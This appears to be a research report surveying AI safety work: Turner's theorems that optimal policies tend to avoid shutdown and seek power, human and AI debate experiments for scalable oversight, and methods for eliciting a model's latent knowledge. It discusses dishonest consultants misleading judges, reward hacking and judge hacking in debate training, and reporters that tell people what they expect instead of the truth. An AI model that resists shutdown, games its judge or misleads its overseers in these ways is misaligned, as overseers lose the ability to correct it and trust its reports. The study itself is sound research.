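Alex Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University under Prasad Tadepalli, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). He had interned at CHAI in 2018 and had changed supervisors to work on AI safety. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) published the mathematics at NeurIPS in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, two years after the first preprint. CHAI supported Turner and two co-authors at Berkeley, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch.

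The original forum post claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Shah and another reader, Vanessa Kosoy, told Turner that he had misinterpreted one of his own results. He corrected the post, then spent several hundred hours extending the theorems and rewriting the paper. An earlier NeurIPS submission had received two very favourable reviews and a very negative one, which Turner said identified real shortcomings. He did not plan to show the argument to prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun until it had passed peer review.

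Forum readers disagreed about whether the work was ready to show to outsiders. One thought even a flawed formalism would help, because critics could say exactly where it failed. Another had spent hours on the paper without understanding it and worried about using it to persuade anyone.

### Power as an average over goals

The theorem concerns finite Markov decision processes, which are models with a limited number of states and actions where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Turner and his co-authors held the environment fixed and varied the reward function.

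Let V*_R(s, γ) be the most reward that any policy can expect to collect from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. The power of s is essentially the average of this number over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An action is power-seeking compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

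Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One branch leads to an "off" state that it can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot must pick one and stay there for good. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the off state has a power of 1/2 and the corridor 3/4.

If the robot is very patient (γ close to 1), it cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the corridor is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. A less patient robot also cares about the reward in the corridor itself. Per time step, the corridor branch is then worth

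(1 − γ) × R(corridor) + γ × (best of the three rooms)

which averages (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. The chance that the off state's reward falls below any value x between 0 and 1 is simply x. The corridor is therefore optimal for a share 1/2 + γ/4 of reward functions. That is half of them for a robot that looks only one step ahead, and 72.5% at γ = 0.9.

The more end states a move keeps available, the more often it is optimal. Turner's post describes a tic-tac-toe position where five moves end the game immediately and a sixth leaves five other endings possible. For a patient player with random rewards, the move that continues the game is optimal half the time, and each of the other moves is optimal 10% of the time.

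### The symmetry condition

These figures depend on the chosen distribution. If D rewarded only the off state, the off state would have the most power and every optimal robot would shut down. The forum version assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. By July 2021 Turner had removed this assumption, and the NeurIPS paper counts rearrangements instead.

Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a reward function as the set of all the ways to reassign its values to the states. If the robot's four end states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. The off state has the highest reward in 6 of them, and a patient robot takes the corridor in the other 18.

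The main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Let A be the set of long-run outcomes down one branch and B the set down another. An outcome can be a single state or a loop through several. The theorem requires that swapping some pairs of states turns every outcome in B into one in A. The outcomes in A and B must also share no states with any other outcome that could be optimal. Then, for every reward function,

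(arrangements where only A contains an optimal outcome) ≥ (arrangements where only B does)

The proof pairs arrangements by swapping the rewards of the off state and the first room. This swap turns every arrangement in which shutdown is best into one in which the first room is best, and it never turns two arrangements into the same one. So the arrangements that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour the corridor.

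One such swap guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the arrangements. The robot has three rooms and so three swaps, each producing a different set of arrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) used this reasoning to raise the guarantee to three-quarters for a similar toy environment.

The 2021 paper has a separate result for agents that discount the future. This result has a stricter condition that requires the paths to match as well as the destinations. The robot's fork fails this condition because the robot can switch off at once but has to cross the corridor to reach a room.

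The definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, one state leads to three end states and has a power of 3/4, while another leads to only two of those three and has a power of 2/3. Yet moving to the less powerful state is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. This problem does not arise at the robot's fork because its branches lead to separate end states.

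The theorem is also about the states where agents end up, not the ones they pass through. It implies that agents tend to avoid shutdown only because they cannot leave the off state. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

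### From the theorem to the worry

The charge of anthropomorphism does not apply within the theorem's model, because the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the layout of the environment and requires no survival instinct. Predicting how real AI systems will behave requires several more premises. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But they wrote that agents of the kind they studied would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, and conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

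One missing premise is about how likely each reward function is. The theorem gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, but developers choose rewards deliberately. The philosopher David Thorstad made this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the fullest critique of the 2021 paper so far. He imagined someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of those preferences favour a crime, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what the person will do. The 2021 paper had anticipated the objection and replied that rewards which do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify, but the theorem provides no evidence for this.

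The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad proposed replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If the robot had ten ways of sleeping instead of one off state, 10 of its 13 end states would be in Dreamland, and a patient robot would go there for about 77% of random reward functions. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. A sensible agent might treat all ten kinds of sleep as the same, but then the number of states doesn't reliably predict what agents will do. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because the theorem's own method leads to the opposite conclusion.

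John Wentworth had raised a related problem in a forum review. The model treats the whole world as a single object without parts, so it cannot easily represent resources or several agents competing for them. Turner agreed.

Even an agent that avoids shutdown does not necessarily threaten anyone. Thorstad noted that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people. Power in the paper's sense is the ability to achieve goals in general, and an agent could seek it to save whales. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that want enough power to disempower humanity permanently and that accept the consequences. Turner and colleagues had themselves written that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others.

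### Turner's reassessment

In a follow-up, also at NeurIPS, Turner and Tadepalli tried to remove the assumption of optimal policies. They conceded that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and considered decision procedures ranging from optimal to random. Their new argument depends on whether a procedure is "retargetable", meaning that changing its parameters, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If more parameter settings lead to outcomes that keep options open than to outcomes that don't, the procedure tends to seek power.

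In July 2022 Turner raised a more basic doubt in a forum essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward does not usually become the thing a trained agent wants. Instead, it strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash, for example, may strengthen its habits of recognising and approaching trash without making it want reward. Similarly, the CoinRun agent earned reward only for coins but learned to run to the right. If goals and rewards can differ this much, the share of reward functions that favour an action is not the same as the share of trained agents that will take it.

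In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) wrote that he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier. He had stayed with familiar problems because proving new theorems felt good, whether or not they were useful. He had also worried too much about being "defensible against criticism". He was still proud of the paper and of having made it possible to prove instrumental convergence.

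On 16 May 2023 he added a warning to the top of the original forum post. He called it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and expected it to harm readers' intuitions about the role of reward in training. He directed them to his essay on reward, and described the 2022 follow-up as more realistic. In October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes imagined retracting the NeurIPS paper so it would stop misleading people.

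*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, another of Turner's forum posts, criticises arguments that dangerous scheming will emerge from scaling up language models with only light further training. Turner did not conclude that every AI system is safe, and the post explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. That exclusion has become more important as companies train models to work as software agents.

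Some readers thought Turner was too hard on his own work. One of them asked in the comments on his retrospective why he regretted the work, and Turner replied that it was better than nothing but unlikely to decide whether anyone solved alignment. The reader answered that others could build on the formalism to design systems without an incentive to seek power. This reader had also often recommended the paper to researchers at DeepMind, especially those in reinforcement learning, because a formal NeurIPS paper suited them much better than Omohundro's. This is good evidence that publication helped the argument reach new readers, though it does not show that the argument was sound.

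Turner later suggested that the theorems might apply more narrowly, to an agent that plans toward a goal of its own, with the goal taking the place of the reward function. Such an agent would at least be trying to maximise the quantity that the theorem varies, but researchers would still need to know which goals training tends to produce. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly found that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. It argued that instrumental convergence is a better guide to behaviour for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

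### How later papers cite the theorem

Turner himself also cited the result loosely. The abstract of the 2022 follow-up summarises it as showing that, in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power. This summary omits the symmetry condition, and the 2021 appendix contains a fully observable environment where the claim fails. The follow-up's appendix gives a more accurate description, which is that the earlier work proved conditions under which at least half of each orbit favours power-seeking.

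Thorstad's critique explains the theorem accurately and quotes the paper's conjecture about resources as a conjecture. But it twice lists a 2020 book chapter on merging with AI, co-written by a different Turner, among the theorems that followed from the paper. It also cites the paper alongside Bostrom's work as an academic defence of concern about existential risk.

These examples only partly support the charge that publication gave the theorem too much weight. Thorstad treated it as a leading formal argument for catastrophe and rejected it after examining its premises, which is how academic criticism should work. However, he cites the NeurIPS paper and its follow-up but none of Turner's later posts, so a philosopher who followed his references would not learn that the lead author had disowned the paper's practical use three years earlier.

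## Scalable oversight experiments at New York University

Bowman's group at NYU studied how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Unlike Turner's theorem, this question required experiments with people. Developers usually tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a false one that sounds right, the model learns to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are true. Scalable oversight is the search for ways people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge themselves.

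### Debate and sandwiching

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training models through debate in a 2018 preprint. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a person judges, and training rewards the winner. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an expert's argument may still understand it once another expert points it out. The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Beth Barnes and Christiano later tried debates on physics questions and reported on the Alignment Forum that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long that the opponent knew it was wrong but couldn't say which step failed. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

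The other proposal came from *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a forum post by Ajeya Cotra (2021), who worked at Open Philanthropy. Cotra wrote that the language model GPT-3 seemed to have absorbed enough medicine to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Cotra suggested "sandwiching" such a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at a task and one more capable. Researchers would look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the experts' judgments. The experts would only check the results at the end.

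One commenter doubted that this could work, arguing that business owners who know no law have hired lawyers for centuries and still get worse contracts than owners who know the law. Another suggested that researchers could easily produce non-experts by giving capable people too little time or withholding some of the facts. The experiments that followed used both methods.

### Sandwiching at Anthropic

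NYU researchers already had a suitable set of questions. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers read each passage in full. To check that skimming was not enough, the researchers gave the questions to people under a tight time limit, and they could answer only about half. People without the limit scored 93.5%, and the best model tested scored 55.4%.

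Bowman led the first sandwiching experiment at Anthropic rather than NYU. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter chatbot. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited, trained and paid the ten participants. NYU contributed QuALITY, one of the two question sets. The other was MMLU, a collection of exam questions by Hendrycks and colleagues. Participants could question the chatbot however they liked, but had only five minutes for each QuALITY question.

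| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. Participants learned to trust the chatbot on facts but not on arithmetic. Some asked about each answer option in a new conversation to expose inconsistencies.

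The table leaves out one participant from each group of five because those two scored higher alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) than the chatbot did. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but dropping these two also makes it harder to see when the model's help is useless. When the remaining participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

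The experiment was also much simpler than Cotra's proposal. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks such as health advice, which have no simple scoring rule. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so an answer key could replace the experts. Their participants questioned a finished model instead of training one, and saw the correct answer after every question, feedback that a real supervisor would not have.

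### Debates about a hidden story

NYU's first two debate experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a passage wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer, but the arguments did not help judges choose between the answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, with the same result. Judges in these experiments could look at the passage for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters.

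In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard QuALITY questions about old science fiction stories but gave them no direct access to the text. Judges could almost never answer these questions from general knowledge. Two debaters read the story, and one was assigned to defend the right answer and the other the wrong one. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

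The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Stopping immediately at 90% scores −0.15 if the judge is right and −3.32 if the judge is wrong, so it pays to report honest probabilities. The small charge for continuing discouraged judges from having the whole story read out to them.

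For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single consultant who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. They intended it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater faces one expert who may be misleading them. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so judges could see as much text per round as in a debate.

| Speakers | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
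|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy, and they needed fewer rounds. Human debate was also the only arrangement in which judges did better on average than they would have by stopping immediately at 50% confidence. In the other arrangements, the penalties for extra rounds and confident mistakes outweighed what judges learned.

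Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never extracted the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. The most common problem in the debates that judges got wrong was that the honest debater overlooked useful evidence, which happened in 46% of them. Michael and colleagues inferred that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse, though they acknowledged that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

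The statistical evidence for the main comparison is weak. The ten-point difference had a p-value of 0.04, or 0.0487 after allowing for differences between judges, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after data collection began, and the mix of participants changed over that time. Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team, so they knew what the study was testing.

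The NYU version of debate also differed from the 2018 proposal. Irving and his co-authors let debaters choose their answers and told judges to vote against anyone caught lying. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers so that one side was always right. They also let judges decide how much a false statement mattered, because human debaters sometimes misread the story. They saw few of the obfuscated arguments that had been a problem in the physics debates, but a quotation can often settle a dispute about a story, and there is no similar way to check a long chain of physical reasoning.

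### GPQA

The debate study made the judge artificially ignorant by hiding a story. David Rein, one of the study's three joint first authors, also led the creation of GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of questions that are hard even when nothing is hidden. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the set, domain experts wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

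To measure the difficulty, Rein and his co-authors gave the questions to highly skilled people from outside the relevant field, with unrestricted web access. These non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and scored 34%, while random guessing would score 25%. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. GPT-4 scored 39% when the set appeared, between the two groups. Because the experts missed so many questions, researchers now mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

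Models have since come close to full marks on GPQA. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. Vals AI, which compares models on standard tests, no longer runs new models on this one. These scores aren't directly comparable with the experts' 65%, because Diamond keeps only questions that the expert checkers got right. But they leave almost no room for experts to outperform the model, so GPQA no longer suits sandwiching as Cotra described it. Researchers can still use it to test whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model, because it has an answer key.

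### When the judge can see everything

Michael and colleagues listed among the limits of their study that a model may surpass its supervisor in reasoning or persuasion, as well as in what it has read. If debate helps only by revealing hidden quotations, it will not help a judge who has all the facts but cannot follow the argument.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with AI models in every role in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine sets of questions, including two versions of GPQA, one with an article explaining the answer that only the debaters could read and one with no article. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only where there was a hidden article. On the other sets, its advantage over the lone judge was small or absent. Much of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments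 therefore probably came from passing evidence to the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also considered consultancy a weak baseline, because it forces the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it chose correctly or not. In debates where one side chose its answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting right ones.

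More recently, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) narrowed down when debate helps without hidden information in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge the solution. They compared this with a consultant that defended its own solution. On a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are plausible, and developers could test for them before relying on debate.

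The closest test of the original hope used human judges, with nothing hidden from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments, on subjects such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was near 50%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

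These results partly address the doubt about hidden text, because the people debate helped lacked expertise, not just access to a document. Individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, far more often than in the NYU study. Among weaker AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The NYU judges also started with no strong opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested people who already had views about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate can therefore correct some existing beliefs, at least on factual claims with a known answer.

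### From student debaters to trained models

In the 2023 study, judges did no better with GPT-4 debaters than with a GPT-4 consultant. The debaters argued poorly, and 35% of the text they quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. Consultancy looked safe partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one.

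In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the hidden-story design with stronger AI debaters. Bowman was a co-author, by then listed under Anthropic. The researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy was the same as with NYU's human debaters. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports the trend that Michael and colleagues had inferred from a single comparison between people and GPT-4.

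At NYU, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates rather than choosing among finished arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they first trained a small Llama 3 model on transcripts of the 2023 human debates and of Khan's AI debates. The model then debated copies of itself and learned to prefer speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had tuned on human verdicts from the same two studies. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training consultants produced no such gain.

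Arnesen and colleagues also tried showing the judge speeches from two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Hearing both sides seems to have mattered more than hearing them rebut each other. This fits Elasky's experiments, where removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

All these studies measured whether judges picked the right answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to the model in training. One copy of a Gemini model solved maths problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model acted as the judge, whose verdicts supplied the reward. Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers grew less accurate, which is reward hacking. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable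 for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when trained on the true answers.

The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs it won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, and warned that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. So the NYU findings carry over to trained AI debaters in some settings, but training rewards a model for exploiting weaknesses in the judge that student debaters may never have found.

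### Debaters, time and data

The 2023 study recruited 12 of its 19 participants from NYU's undergraduate debate team. Another was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. All 19 were NYU employees, and judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score. The researchers held regular sessions to discuss debates that had gone wrong, and took almost a year to get from pilots to final results. The US National Science Foundration, Open Philanthropy, and the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt supported the work.

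Organizations other than universities can also buy human judgment. Anthropic bought it from Surge AI, and Khan's team used more than a thousand hours of judges' time from another annotation company. NYU's more distinctive contribution was the care that language-processing researchers take over test questions and human comparisons. For example, Michael and colleagues asked debaters after each session whether the official answer was really correct, and used the replies to estimate that even perfect judges would score only 92.5%.

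The group also published its two failed experiments, stating the failure in both titles, and used them in the 2023 paper to explain the new design. The group released the new debates as data, which Arnesen and colleagues used to train their model on arguments written by a university debate team.

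## Latent knowledge and truthfulness: work at Berkeley and Oxford

In a debate, the judge has to work out the truth from the models' arguments. If a model already knows the answer, having it report that answer would be simpler. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why this is hard. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had recently founded, which released it as an online document instead of submitting it to a conference.

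### The diamond and the camera

Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences stop a thief, but others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts look just as good. To forecast what a doctored camera will show, the model must use information about the tampering. Information that the model uses but people cannot see in its output is called latent knowledge.

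The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter" to the network, a part that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms and answers from that. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

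The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people label the cases correctly. But when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people labelling the cases ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because it makes the same mistake.

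ARC looked for a solution that would work in the worst case. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it would fail, however unlikely that world is. ARC invited proposals from the public in early 2022. It received 197 and awarded $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, but most of the proposals explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

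*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* later stated the worry as a theorem. It calls an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if the AI considers it the most probable answer. If the people giving feedback make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that judges an AI only by its behaviour cannot guarantee an honest AI, because it may produce one that predicts their verdicts instead. If they do make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern the AI can learn, every fully capable AI that results will be dishonest.

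The theorem assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC had described translating between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty, so the theorem leaves out much of what ARC found hard. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and a group at Berkeley had already tried one.

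### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns was a PhD student at Berkeley, supervised by Dan Klein and by Jacob Steinhardt, who helped promote "ML safety" as an academic label. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a model's knowledge without using its answers or any human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

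1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). One version is true and the other false.
2. Feed both versions to the language model and record its activations, the numbers that its hidden layers produce.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". Otherwise the final word would be the easiest difference to find.
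4. Fit a probe, a small formula that turns the activations into a probability p that the text is true. The language model itself does not change.

The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights that minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly, so the second term penalises indecision. Here is the loss for two invented pairs of probabilities:

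| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Inconsistency | Indecision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.26 |

The pairs are equally inconsistent, but the second has a much higher loss because its probabilities are close to 0.5. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The first pair gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which means "yes".

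Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 would leave the loss at 0.05, so the loss cannot be used to tell which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the more accurate one. This does use the correct answers, but only to choose between the two readings, and the reported accuracy can therefore never fall below 50%. They suggested a way to make the choice without labels but did not use it in these tests.

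On ten sets of questions, the researchers compared CCS with ordinary prompting, in which the model picks the likelier answer. They calibrated the prompting so that each answer came up half the time, which raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. To set an upper limit for comparison, they trained a probe on the correct answers.

| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Probe trained on correct answers |
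|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat prompting by four points, about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the upper limit. Most of that gain came from T5, and without it the average gain is just under two points. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

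A more relevant test for the original problem is whether CCS still works when the model's own answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model scored 83.8%. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a series of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way. The unfamiliar format may therefore have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy more than the false answers did.

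### The paper and the forum post

Burns published a companion post on the forum in December 2022, the month the preprint appeared. The paper begins by noting that models trained to imitate or please people sometimes output falsehoods, a problem any language researcher would recognise. It cites ARC's report only under related work, explaining that ARC studies the worst case theoretically, whereas Burns and colleagues study the problem empirically in current models. The conclusion briefly mentions that future models might have reasons to lie to their evaluators.

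Burns started the forum post from those future models, asking how researchers could learn anything about a model that knows far more than people by experimenting on one that knows less. He answered that a method without human labels does not depend on how hard a question is for people, so its success today is better evidence that it will work later.

In the post, Burns was also more candid about what the experiments had left open. He wrote that he and his coauthors had not shown that current models have beliefs in any deep sense, or that CCS could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a person would say. The second gap is ARC's human simulator problem, which the paper's list of limitations does not include.

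Burns planned to close it by listing all the truth-like features in a very capable model and comparing them on questions too hard for any person. He expected there to be only a few, such as "what is true" and "what people would say". On these questions, the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should give one near 0% or 100%. One reader replied that a model could contain an astronomical number of truth-like features, because it could combine groups of facts (such as those that one political party accepts) in many ways.

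The paper counts as a conversion of ARC's problem under this report's test, because it credits ARC's report and aims at the same kind of knowledge. Burns and colleagues dropped the demand for a worst-case guarantee, which made experiments possible. Discussion of the most important question, whose beliefs the probe finds, stayed on the forum. Not all forum readers noticed the caveats, and one later wrote that many people had greatly overrated the results. Burns and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR in 2023 and openly listed "AI alignment" and "honesty" among its keywords.

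### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The fullest criticism came from Google in another academic paper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, included Rohin Shah and Vladimir Mikulik, who had both worked on goal misgeneralization. They first proved that the CCS loss is not specific to knowledge. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

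[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0

So a probe that detects whether a question contains the letter "q" could score as well as one that detects the truth. The proof shows only that such probes can exist in theory, and training a simple probe on a real model's activations might never produce one.

Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

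Because real data rarely contains anything so odd, the prompt in the next experiment mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With a version of another model that had been trained to follow instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

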